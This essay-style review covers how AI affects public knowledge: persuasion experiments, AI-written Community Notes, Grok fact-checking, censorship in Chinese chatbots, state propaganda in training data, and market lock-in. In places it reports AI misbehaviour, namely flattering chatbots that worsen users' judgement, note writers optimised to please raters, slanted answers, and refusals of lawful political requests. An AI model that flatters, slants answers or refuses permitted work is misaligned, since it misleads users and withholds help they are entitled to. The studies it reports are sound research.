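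Five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from voters, but people already give it to a chatbot they consult every day.

In their review of AI's epistemic risks, Yang and colleagues treat persuasion as one of three main dangers, along with people letting AI do their thinking for them and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas in circulation. They expect the three to make one another worse. For instance, someone who has got out of the habit of thinking problems through might be easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues' results fit this only partly. AI more easily changed the minds of people who trusted it, but frequent users were harder to persuade than other people.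 Perhaps experience with chatbots makes people more wary, although people who use AI a lot may have been harder to persuade to begin with.

### Public notes written by AI

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the closest thing to a large real-world test of Forethought's mechanism. Volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate one another's proposals. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Slaughter and colleagues found that people reposted misleading posts 46 per cent less after a note appeared.

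Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too, though only people can rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI writer produced 52 per cent of all the notes X displayed in June 2026. No human had proposed a note for 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note, so AI has probably extended the system to posts that would otherwise have gone uncorrected. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86 per cent in the first year. These figures come from the company that runs both X and the AI writer, but it publishes the program and the data on notes and ratings.

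There is also independent evidence that the notes are good. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than the human notes, and right-leaning raters scored them about 1 point higher. Yet X displayed 13 per cent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. One likely reason is that the AI had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

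Higher ratings don't necessarily mean greater accuracy. Miller and colleagues train their AI to write notes that raters will find helpful, and the persuasion experiments suggest that people are easily impressed by confident claims they can't check. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree should catch partisan errors, but not errors that appeal to both sides. Someone should regularly check a random sample of displayed notes against their sources, to see whether accuracy falls as the AI gets better at pleasing raters.

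Many people will still read a post and move on before an AI-written note appears. Half the posts are already more than three hours old when they reach the AI writers' largest feed, and a note then needs about ten ratings before X can display it.

### Asking a chatbot

Many users no longer wait for a note. They reply to a post and ask Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether it is true. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, this was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.7 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025 in *@Grok Is This True?*

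Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Only 3.3 per cent carried a Community Note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51 per cent of the posts true. Doubt about true statements is therefore a large part of the problem, and human fact-checkers rarely deal with it. Only 11 per cent of verdicts from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact are "true" or "mostly true", and X's rules prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post. In the model above, honest people have less reason to stay honest if others wrongly take them for liars, so a chatbot that clears them could do as much good as one that exposes liars.

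Grok's accuracy is harder to judge. On 188 posts, it agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. By this measure it is nearly as good as a professional, but the professionals disagree too often to be a good standard of accuracy. Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, so most users had to trust the answer or check it themselves.

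Grok does worse when news is breaking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how it struggled in June 2025, when users asked it about the many recycled clips and AI-generated videos of strikes. Indicator thinks Grok may be right more often than not across many posts, but advises against trusting it on fast-moving stories or images of conflict.

Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats to ask Perplexity, which looks like the start of Gooen's scenario, in which every creed has its own AI. So far, though, the two AIs have given similar answers. In a sample of several hundred posts, Perplexity agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones.

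Grok's answers often reach only a small audience, so they punish liars less than a note that everyone sees. They may also replace some public notes. Submissions of Community Notes fell substantially around the time Grok arrived on X in March 2025, although AI writers have since increased the number of notes shown. But *Asking Grok* (2026) found little overlap between the posts that users ask Grok about and those that get notes, so many of Grok's answers probably concern posts that would never have had a note.

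### Does AI learn to persuade faster than it learns to be right?

A commenter on Forethought's essay about AI and epistemics doubts that AI will help equally with all subjects. Developers can improve AI quickly where they can check its answers quickly. A computer can test a program or a formal proof in seconds, and a user shows within minutes whether a reply has persuaded her. Nobody can check as quickly whether a moral argument is sound or a thirty-year strategy is wise. The commenter therefore expects AI to improve much faster at mathematics, programming and manipulation than at philosophy, strategy or even economics. The commenter still can't, for example, give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy opinion of its conclusions.

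The persuasion experiments support part of this. The model used to pick the most convincing replies was trained on 56,283 conversations in which people stated their opinions before and after. Researchers can collect this feedback on any subject, even where they can't check the truth. For example, they can find out the same day whether an AI has convinced someone that a tax cut will raise growth, but it would take years to find out whether the tax cut actually raises growth.

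Forecasting falls somewhere in between, because events eventually show who was right. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, still beat the best language model it had tested. If the gap kept closing at the same rate, models would match superforecasters around late 2026. That would be real progress in a subject without instant feedback. But most questions in such tests resolve within months, so success on them is little evidence that models can make good forecasts for 2050.

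AI-written notes are a small-scale test of AI as a researcher, since for each one it has to find sources and decide what they show. Li and Bakker's AI had a clear advantage over human writers on health and conspiracy theories, where there are good sources, but little or none on posts about AI-generated content, where there is often nothing to look up. Miller and colleagues report that human writers often do well on topics that change rapidly or need a feel for nuance. Both findings fit the objection, though the AI's advantage here depends as much on whether a good source exists as on how quickly anyone can check the answer.

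The best reply to the objection is that most checking doesn't need deep judgement. Another comment on the essay points out that people get nearly all their information about the wider world second-hand, through long chains of repetition and summary. Much of finding out what is true therefore means tracing those chains back and checking whether each source supports the next. This is clerical work, and AI can do enormous amounts of it. For example, an AI that can't tell whether a pension reform is wise can still find that the main figure used to support it comes from a study of a different country.

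This reply works well for facts and less well for conclusions. An argument for a bad pension reform may cite forty figures that are all correct and all favourable to it. To see what is missing, a checker has to know what a fair summary would include, which takes the kind of judgement the objection is about.

### How liars would adapt

Liars will use AI too, and they can test their work on the same tools that readers use. Suppose a rhetoric detector flags 90 per cent of misleading speeches. A speechwriter can have an AI rewrite the speech twenty times, at almost no cost, and check each version. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent, and that version may leave listeners with the same false impression as the original.

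Rewording a false claim doesn't fool a tool that traces provenance. If a minister claims that a hospital trial proved a drug safe, the tool looks for the trial. To fool it with an invented trial, he needs a hospital willing to confirm the trial, a register entry from before it began, and doctors who don't deny it. AI can write a convincing report in seconds, but it can't easily put records into archives that other people control. Forethought therefore expects provenance tracing to favour honest people even after liars adapt, though it admits that it hasn't studied the question in depth. It thinks rhetoric detectors would still do some good by forcing politicians to use subtler language.

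Provenance tracing has weaknesses too. Fake journals can cite one another until a claim appears to have a dozen independent sources, so the tool has to detect when those sources share one origin. Governments control many archives and can falsify them. An honest witness may be unable to prove where her video came from, and a whistleblower may need to hide where a document came from, so a public that ignored everything without a clear origin would miss some important truths. Provenance tracing also doesn't stop people from misleading others with genuine facts.

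A politician could also protect his track record by making only dull, safe statements, or by deleting predictions that turned out badly. Forethought suggests recording deletions and giving credit for claims that are interesting as well as true. A politician with a bad score could attack the scoring tool as biased, or support a rival tool that scores him better. In a divided country this may work better than trying to fool the original tool, because he only needs his supporters to distrust it.

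### Which claims become easier to settle

AI should make it much easier to check claims about what is on record, such as what a minister said last year, what a budget contains or what a study found. Checking them is mostly clerical work, and the originals are hard to fake as long as several independent people hold copies. Lies about the record should become less common wherever the results of these checks are public and voters still care about them.

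When a falsehood is old and well studied, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, honest AI can use the ample evidence against it to address each person's particular doubts. But an AI that lies can revive the falsehood about as easily. The outcome therefore depends on how developers build their systems and on whether people who have heard a lie also see a correction.

Liars have an advantage in the first few hours after news breaks. A fake video of an explosion can spread before there are any reliable reports to compare it with, and AI makes such videos cheap to make. Most of these lies won't last long, but a few hours may be enough to start a riot or a bank run.

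AI will probably help least in establishing the truth about large questions that nobody can settle soon, such as whether a policy will work in twenty years or whether an ethical argument is sound. It can check the facts on both sides, but its ability to persuade people of an answer will likely improve faster than its ability to find the right one. Some of the decisions Forethought most wants societies to make well are of this kind, including how to manage AI systems that don't share human aims and whether to give AI systems rights.

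## Can governments or companies use AI to hold beliefs in place?

In the 1990s, Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed television stations to support President Alberto Fujimori. He filmed many of the people he paid, presumably to stop them from turning against him. In September 2000, a cable channel he had not bribed aired a leaked film of him handing cash to a congressman. By the end of November, Fujimori had fled to Japan and lost office.

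Deliberate distortion on this scale needs many helpers, such as editors, censors and officials, and any of them can expose it or refuse to go on. It provokes opposition once people notice it. It also misinforms the ruler, because subordinates who must repeat good news in public soon start reporting it in private too. In 1958 and 1959, Chinese officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state collected grain as if the reports were true, and tens of millions of people starved. Farm managers' answers to Lysenko's questionnaires misled Soviet leaders in the same way.

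### Rulers who deceive more than they terrorise

Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many dictators now rely on deception where earlier ones relied on terror. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, the share with more than ten political killings a year fell from 62 per cent of those who took power in the 1980s to 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held over 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent of those who took power in the 1970s to 16 per cent of those who did so in the 2000s.

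In Guriev and Treisman's theory, a small informed elite can tell whether the ruler is competent. The public can't observe this directly, and revolts if it concludes that he is incompetent. An incompetent ruler can bribe the elite, censor it, or blame outsiders for hard times, but paying for this lowers living standards. Deception works best if the elite is small and the media are easy to control. Highly developed countries usually have too many informed people to silence, and in very poor countries terror is often cheaper than deception.

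Deception also has to stay hidden. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which left them vulnerable to takeover by its allies. Open violence can ruin a ruler's image as capable. Guriev and Treisman cite a count of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government killed more than 25 people while suppressing an unarmed protest. The killings led more people to mobilise in 30 per cent of these cases, and members of the security forces defected in 17 per cent.

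Gallup surveys support the idea of an informed elite, but not a large gap between it and the public. In countries with a free press, people with and without degrees gave similar answers when asked whether their media had a lot of freedom. Where the press was less free, people with degrees were less likely to say yes, by nearly 8 percentage points at most. So either many people without degrees recognize the censorship, or many people with degrees don't.

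This kind of rule has weaknesses. A ruler can't hide a recession from people who have lost their jobs, and economic growth produces more educated people, whom he must then silence. He may also go back to ruling by fear. Vladimir Putin was one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples of this kind of ruler, but since March 2022 Russian law has allowed prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army.

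### Propaganda without helpers

Forethought argues that the need for willing accomplices has historically limited how far information can be distorted, because fewer people will help as the lies get worse. AI could do much of the accomplices' work, making it easier to keep distorting information in the same direction. It could also change public information faster than people and institutions can adapt.

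Suppose each helper has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the scheme in any year. The chance that somebody exposes it within ten years is then 63 per cent with 1,000 helpers and 2 per cent with 20. These numbers are invented, but Montesinos had this kind of problem because everyone he paid became a possible witness.

The best reply is that a ruler who replaces human helpers with AI still has opponents and bad information. Automated propaganda can't put goods in empty shops, and a ruler who floods the country with false reports still has to find out which reports are true. The ruler also still needs people to train the AI, and one engineer who leaks its instructions can reveal more than one editor could. Some AI models may also refuse the work, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories.

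But AI may also weaken the second limit by making distortion harder to notice. Critics can challenge a lie in a newspaper because every reader gets the same text, whereas a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, who may never learn that it left something out.

### What China requires of its chatbots

China issued rules for public generative AI services in 2023. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Article 21 applies existing penalties to violations. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

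The Chinese state leaves most of the censoring to the companies, as it does on social media. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of them, while five American models refused at most 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

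Language explains only part of this, since asking in English changed the refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. The Chinese model that refused least came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu still don't claim the rules caused the refusals, because the companies also differ in their data, engineering and customers.

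Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the cities and the name of the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China than when it was abroad or in an invented place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the purpose was to support the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors left up much harsh criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together.

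The broader comparison by country is much less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But a difference that large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

A high refusal rate doesn't by itself show censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Claude Opus 5 complied with requests for 83 per cent of these claims, but for only 70 per cent of the harmless claims used for comparison. Its refusals came from a general caution about politics, but the benchmark attributes some refusals by two Chinese companies' models to censorship.

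Companies under the same law also behave differently. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested four models on 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen framed 94 per cent of its answers as the Communist Party would, and DeepSeek 78 per cent. GLM, another Chinese model, never did, and 88 per cent of its answers were accurate. The sample is small, but it suggests that the law doesn't fully determine how a chatbot answers.

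It is also unclear how much of this control remains when companies abroad use Chinese models. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of a group of mostly Western models on sensitive Chinese subjects but not on American ones. When the model ran on Amazon's cloud service, its answers did not differ on either, so some of the control may lie in DeepSeek's own service rather than in the model. But Liu and colleagues found the extra caution about China even in models that anyone can download.

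### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots it has no power to regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training AI, shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese part, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

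Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who excluded official newspapers would still collect most of the material. Propaganda is also free to read, while many independent newspapers now charge for access or block AI companies.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, a freely available model from Meta, extra training on different kinds of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model called China an autocracy, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy.

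The commercial evidence is less direct, because companies don't publish their training data. Several commercial models completed distinctive phrases from state media between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the time, so they had probably seen the text in training. When nine human judges compared translated answers from GPT-3.5, they found those originally given in Chinese more favourable to China's government about 75 per cent of the time. They showed no such preference for answers about other subjects.

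Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. Where governments allowed less press freedom, models tended to describe them more favourably in the country's own language than in English. But countries with less press freedom differ from others in many other ways, and people who write in a country's language may like that country more. The Llama experiment makes it plausible that propaganda influences models, but it used a small model and can't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from propaganda.

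The researchers think this influence has so far been unintentional. Now that governments know about it, they have a reason to publish more freely available text, consistently worded and intended for chatbots. They would not need help from anyone inside the AI companies.

### Owners and customers

The owner of a chatbot can change its answers much faster. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. That July, one of Grok's replies to a user was that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, apologised for the reply and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates instead. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok that year and found that answers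 to more than half had moved to the right by July.

Musk needed only a few people to rewrite Grok's instructions, whereas a newspaper owner who wanted a new editorial line would have to persuade or replace his staff. But Grok posts many of its answers in public, so users noticed the changes at once and mocked them, and they could easily switch to another chatbot. A single company would therefore struggle to hold beliefs in place, unless its customers didn't notice the slant or preferred it. A government that can give orders to every company and block foreign rivals could do it much more easily.

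Owners also make mistakes when they try to correct a bias. Gemini generated historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures of people, apparently because Google had tried too hard to make the pictures diverse. Google suspended its ability to generate pictures of people in 2024.

The American government has tried to influence chatbots through what it buys. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of a dogma that models must not favour. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts.

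The order applies only to what the government buys, so it is much weaker than a rule requiring approval for every public chatbot before release. It also lets developers meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions and tests, which could help outsiders find a hidden slant. But it gives officials some power to decide what counts as neutral, and a developer may find it cheaper to build one model that suits the government than to build a second for everyone else. Developers' own tests don't settle whether a model is neutral. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude 94 per cent for political even-handedness, but Anthropic had designed the test itself.

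### Do these answers change what people believe?

Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues, and Waight and colleagues all measured models' answers, but not whether users believed them. The persuasion experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds, but in those experiments the chatbot's task was to persuade, usually over several minutes. A slightly flattering answer about Xi Jinping may have much less effect, or it may have more over time because the user doesn't know that anyone is trying to persuade her.

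The effect of a refusal is even harder to judge. Pan and Xu expect it to matter most for people who don't know that a subject is sensitive, since someone who asks about Tiananmen to test the chatbot already knows the answer. But an uninformed person might become curious when a chatbot changes the subject. Some of the students in Beijing ignored free access to foreign news, which suggests that curiosity can't be relied on. They had a working alternative, however, which most users of a censored chatbot don't have.

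There is similarly little evidence that Grok's changes affected its users' politics. People who dislike its answers can leave, so its user base could move to the right without anyone changing their views.

### Watching what people read and say

Surveillance can hold beliefs in place by making people afraid to look things up or to tell one another what they think. It used to take a lot of labour. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 180,000 informers for a population of 16 million. Some small AI models can now read a million words for less than 20 cents. If 16 million people each wrote or said 10,000 words a day within reach of a microphone or a computer, reading all of it would cost at most about $32,000 a day.

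Acting on the results would be harder. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, the police would have 16,000 false alarms to investigate. They could hire people to investigate, which would mean relying on human helpers again, or punish people without checking, which would probably turn some loyal people into opponents.

The best-known evidence of self-censorship predates modern chatbots. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were monitoring. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism then fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. In a survey of American writers later in 2013 by PEN, an association that defends free expression, about one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The writers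 who replied may have been unusually worried about surveillance, but the Wikipedia figures don't depend on self-reports.

Evidence on AI surveillance comes mainly from Chinese cities. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Where they had bought more, fewer protests followed weather that usually brings protesters out.

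These studies measured reading, writing and protest. People who stop protesting haven't necessarily changed their minds and may be hiding what they think, as people did in Eastern Europe before 1989. AI could prolong this silence if it let the police deter everyone who might speak first, but the silence would still depend on the police.

### Would the rulers know the truth?

A ruler who distorts public information might keep accurate information for himself. But Forethought thinks he could end up misleading himself if his own AI learns from the information he has distorted.

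Some governments have tried to stay better informed than the public. China's state news agency, Xinhua, writes confidential bulletins for officials about events it leaves out of its public reports. The government also has reason to tolerate some online complaints because they reveal corrupt officials and failing policies. Chatbots may undermine this arrangement. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused even some criticism that had little to do with organising people. A company that can be punished for saying too much has reason to be overcautious.

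AI could also give rulers a new source of information, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell an official. But if people learn that the police read their conversations, they will become as careful with the chatbot as they are with the police. So the more a ruler punishes people for what they say in private, the less he will learn about what they think.

An informed ruler should make fewer disastrous mistakes, but he needs people around him who know the truth and might reveal it. Suppose a crisis comes one year in ten, and an informed ruler survives nine crises in ten while a misled one survives half. As before, each person who knows the truth has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of exposing the ruler, which would bring him down.

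| Ruler | Yearly risk from a crisis | Yearly risk from exposure | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled | 5% | None | 20 years |
| Informed, with 400 people who know the truth | 1% | 3.9% | About 20 years |
| Informed, with 40 people who know the truth | 1% | 0.4% | About 72 years |

With these invented numbers, 400 confidants cancel the advantage of being informed. If AI analysts could replace most of them, rulers would have much more reason to keep the truth for themselves. This may be the most important effect of replacing helpers with AI, because it would also weaken the third limit on propaganda, which is that propaganda misinforms the ruler.

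The AI analysts would have to be accurate, though. An official who doubts a chatbot's answer in Chinese can now ask again in English, or ask a foreign model. That check would no longer work if every country polluted its public information. The official would then need an archive that nobody had falsified and people who could recognise a wrong answer.

A misled ruler may fall sooner than an informed one but leave the public ignorant for longer. If an informed ruler falls, his successors can open his files, and the public may learn the truth quickly. A misled ruler may leave no accurate files, so even successors who wanted the truth would have to rebuild the statistics, the archives and the habit of honest reporting.

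## Which early choices about AI tools would be hard to undo?

Societies might also get stuck with bad ways of forming beliefs without anyone intending it, just because of which AI tools people adopted first. Lukas Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought and the 2026 essay by Forethought both argue that this could happen. Their argument has four premises:

- People who reason well are better at recognising tools that would help them reason better still, and people who reason badly are worse at it.
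- This reinforcement is stronger than the forces that correct it.
- AI changes how people form beliefs faster than institutions can adapt.
- Early AI systems shape later ones, through the text they produce, the trust they win and what users come to expect.

If all four are true, a small early difference could grow into a large and lasting one. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) adds that early changes affect who has power and which tools exist when later changes arrive.

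Finnveden considers this argument weaker than the case that AI's effect on public knowledge matters at all. He can easily imagine AI companies working steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis, or using their systems almost entirely for technical research. He takes this as a hint that people's actions now could decide which happens, but admits that his ability to imagine both may only reflect his own ignorance.

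### Recognising a better tool

According to Forethought's 2024 essay, people often choose to learn the truth when they can clearly see how. If they start with poor enough judgement, they can't tell which methods lead to the truth, so they have no reason to switch to a better one.

The experiments described earlier support this for tools whose errors are hard to see. People could hardly tell when an AI was making false claims, and they preferred the flattering chatbot that made their judgement worse. But people will stop using a tool whose errors are obvious, such as one that gives the wrong train times, even if they reason badly.

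People can also choose a good AI tool without judging it themselves, just as patients rely on licences to choose a doctor. But they then have to judge whether to trust whoever certifies the tool. Finnveden therefore wants many institutions with different political affiliations to be able to check AI systems, so that most people can find at least one they trust.

### Correction at human speed

Forethought describes two forces that have kept public knowledge from getting much better or much worse. First, either change takes human effort, and even propagandists need helpers. Second, people adapt. Liars become more sophisticated when checking improves, and people who lose trust in their sources find new ways to check. Forethought expects AI to do much of the work and to bring change faster than people can adapt. It accepts that improvement or decline would stop somewhere, since some things are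 too complex to know and people won't believe just anything. It also concedes that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement.

Finnveden suggests in *Project ideas* that AI could weaken a third force, which is that groups with false beliefs about the world have tended to lose influence to groups with accurate ones. China's rulers, for example, lost influence when foreign armies defeated them. If AI made all the important decisions, a government could believe almost anything and still win wars. Finnveden says it is unclear how much this force has mattered.

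Rapid change can trap a society only if the society passes a tipping point before its slower institutions catch up. In the first worked example, the society had to bring the cost of checking back from 6 to 4 before its share of checkers fell below 40 per cent. If the cost had risen to 8 instead, the society would have had about a third as long to reverse the rise.

Institutions can also adapt quickly. Less than a year after X first let AI systems propose Community Notes, one of them was writing half the notes X displayed. China issued its rules for chatbots within eight months of ChatGPT's release, which shows that institutions can move quickly in a bad direction too. Neither essay measures whether reinforcement outweighs correction, and the historical cases can't settle the question, because people in those societies did their writing, checking and lying without AI.

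### How an early lead can decide a market

A Pólya urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the balls represent users of two chatbots, each draw represents a newcomer copying a randomly chosen user. The share of red balls eventually settles, but Mailler (2023) explains that it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

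Suppose the first three draws are all red, so that the urn holds four red balls and one blue. The expected final share of red is then 0.8. To see why, let *s* be the red share when there are *N* balls. The next draw adds *s* red balls on average, so the expected new share is

(*sN* + *s*)/(*N* + 1) = *s*.

The expected share of red therefore stays wherever it is. Blue has only a one in 16 chance of ending up with a majority. If the three extra reds arrive when there are 500 balls of each colour, the expected final share of red is 503/1,003, or 0.5015. The same three users shift the expected share about 200 times as much at the start as they do later.

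Neither colour takes over completely, because the chance of drawing red is exactly equal to red's share, so a lead has no tendency to grow. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general urn in which that chance can be any function of the share. Suppose each newcomer asks two random users, follows them if they agree, and asks another two if they don't. The chance of choosing red is then

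*s*²/[*s*² + (1 − *s*)²].

With a market share of 0.6, the leader has a 0.69 chance of attracting each newcomer, and with a share of 0.8 the chance is 0.94. Because it attracts more than its share of newcomers, its lead grows until it has practically the whole market.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained why products might behave like this. In his model, a product improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Half the buyers naturally prefer product A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

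Suppose buyers choose between products A and B. Each buyer values the one she naturally prefers by 10 more, and each earlier user of a product makes it worth 1 more. Once A is 11 users ahead, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, and so does every later buyer. One product will reach such a lead after 121 purchases on average. After another 1,000 people buy A, someone who naturally prefers B would lose 1,001 by choosing it. A subsidy of 20 would have tipped the early market toward either product, but it would now be too small to change anyone's choice.

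The result depends on how much a product gains from extra users. If extra users could add at most 8 to a product's value, nobody would give up a preference worth 10, and both products would survive. Chatbots gain something from extra users, since developers can learn from their conversations and spend the revenue on better models. But a chatbot, unlike a telephone, still works if none of your friends use it, so increasing returns are probably weaker for chatbots.

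### The keyboard and the video recorder

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it was much worse than a layout August Dvorak had designed in the 1930s. Typists kept learning QWERTY because most machines used it, and manufacturers kept making QWERTY machines because most typists had learned it. David repeated a claim that typists who switched to Dvorak recovered the cost of retraining within ten days.

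The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in 1990. They pointed out that Dvorak had probably been involved in the most favourable tests, and that a government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining. If they are right, QWERTY is a poor example, because the world never lost much by choosing it.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence. It is harmless if the options are equally good, like driving on the left or the right. It is regrettable if the choice turns out badly but nobody could have known. It is remediable if someone knew, or could have known, of a better option that was worth the cost of switching. They accept that the first two kinds are common, but think the third is rare because people can profit by preventing it. In one of Arthur's examples, a product that looks worse at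 first becomes better after many people adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that if 100 people will eventually adopt one of the two, the owner of the better product could afford to spend 2,090 on attracting them, while the owner of the worse one could afford only 1,450.

Their main historical case is the video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with tapes that recorded for four hours instead of two, and outsold Betamax within months. Betamax lost even though people wanted to swap tapes with their friends, which favored the format more people already owned.

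In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) calls it circular to argue that markets can't have made a serious mistake because somebody would have made money by correcting it. He also asks why critics of a market outcome must prove that it is far from the best possible, when its defenders don't have to prove that it is close. He thinks that to show path dependence, critics only need to show that several stable paths existed and that something unrelated to their merits determined which one was taken. But he concedes that most such arrangements face disruption more often than the keyboard has.

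Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger argument about keyboards. If another layout had been better, a company with thousands of typists could have retrained them and kept the profit without waiting for anyone else to switch. Market competition works less well for promoting truthful AI, because it depends on buyers noticing that a product is better. Few people can tell that a chatbot slants its account of a war, whereas anyone could see that a football game didn't fit on a two-hour videotape. Much of the benefit of an honest chatbot also goes to people who don't pay for it, such as those its customer would otherwise have misled.

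Foresight may not prevent lock-in either. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that well-informed buyers would all choose the product that will be better in the end. But Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, finds that expectations can make lock-in more likely. For instance, if everyone expects a product to win, that alone is a reason to choose it.

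### Why people stay with a search engine

Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches. To study why, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). These are the results for people who had been using Google.

| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Made people choose a default search engine | 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing |
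| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then made people choose | 58% accepted, and a third of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and Bing still had 46% of their market after two months |
| Reversed the order of Bing's search results | Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance |

Most people who had to choose between Google and Bing stayed with Google, but many who had tried Bing liked it better than they had expected. Similarly, the students in Beijing valued foreign news only after someone paid them to read it. Inattention also kept people using the same search engine. Of those who still used Bing long after the two-day offer ended, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

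A default search engine is a weak form of lock-in. It can last for years, even though a regulator could change it with little harm to users. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the typical user of Google's browser would use Bing for two weeks in return for $3.20. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share by 39 percentage points, but would leave many people with a search engine they strongly disliked. Making it the default for a while and then asking people to choose would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users almost no worse off.

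The last row of the table is less encouraging, because few people seem to have left over the reordered results even though they noticed the results were worse. The estimate is imprecise, and the true loss of users could have been as large as 9 points. Still, a chatbot is unlikely to lose many users over a hidden slant if people tolerate even errors they notice.

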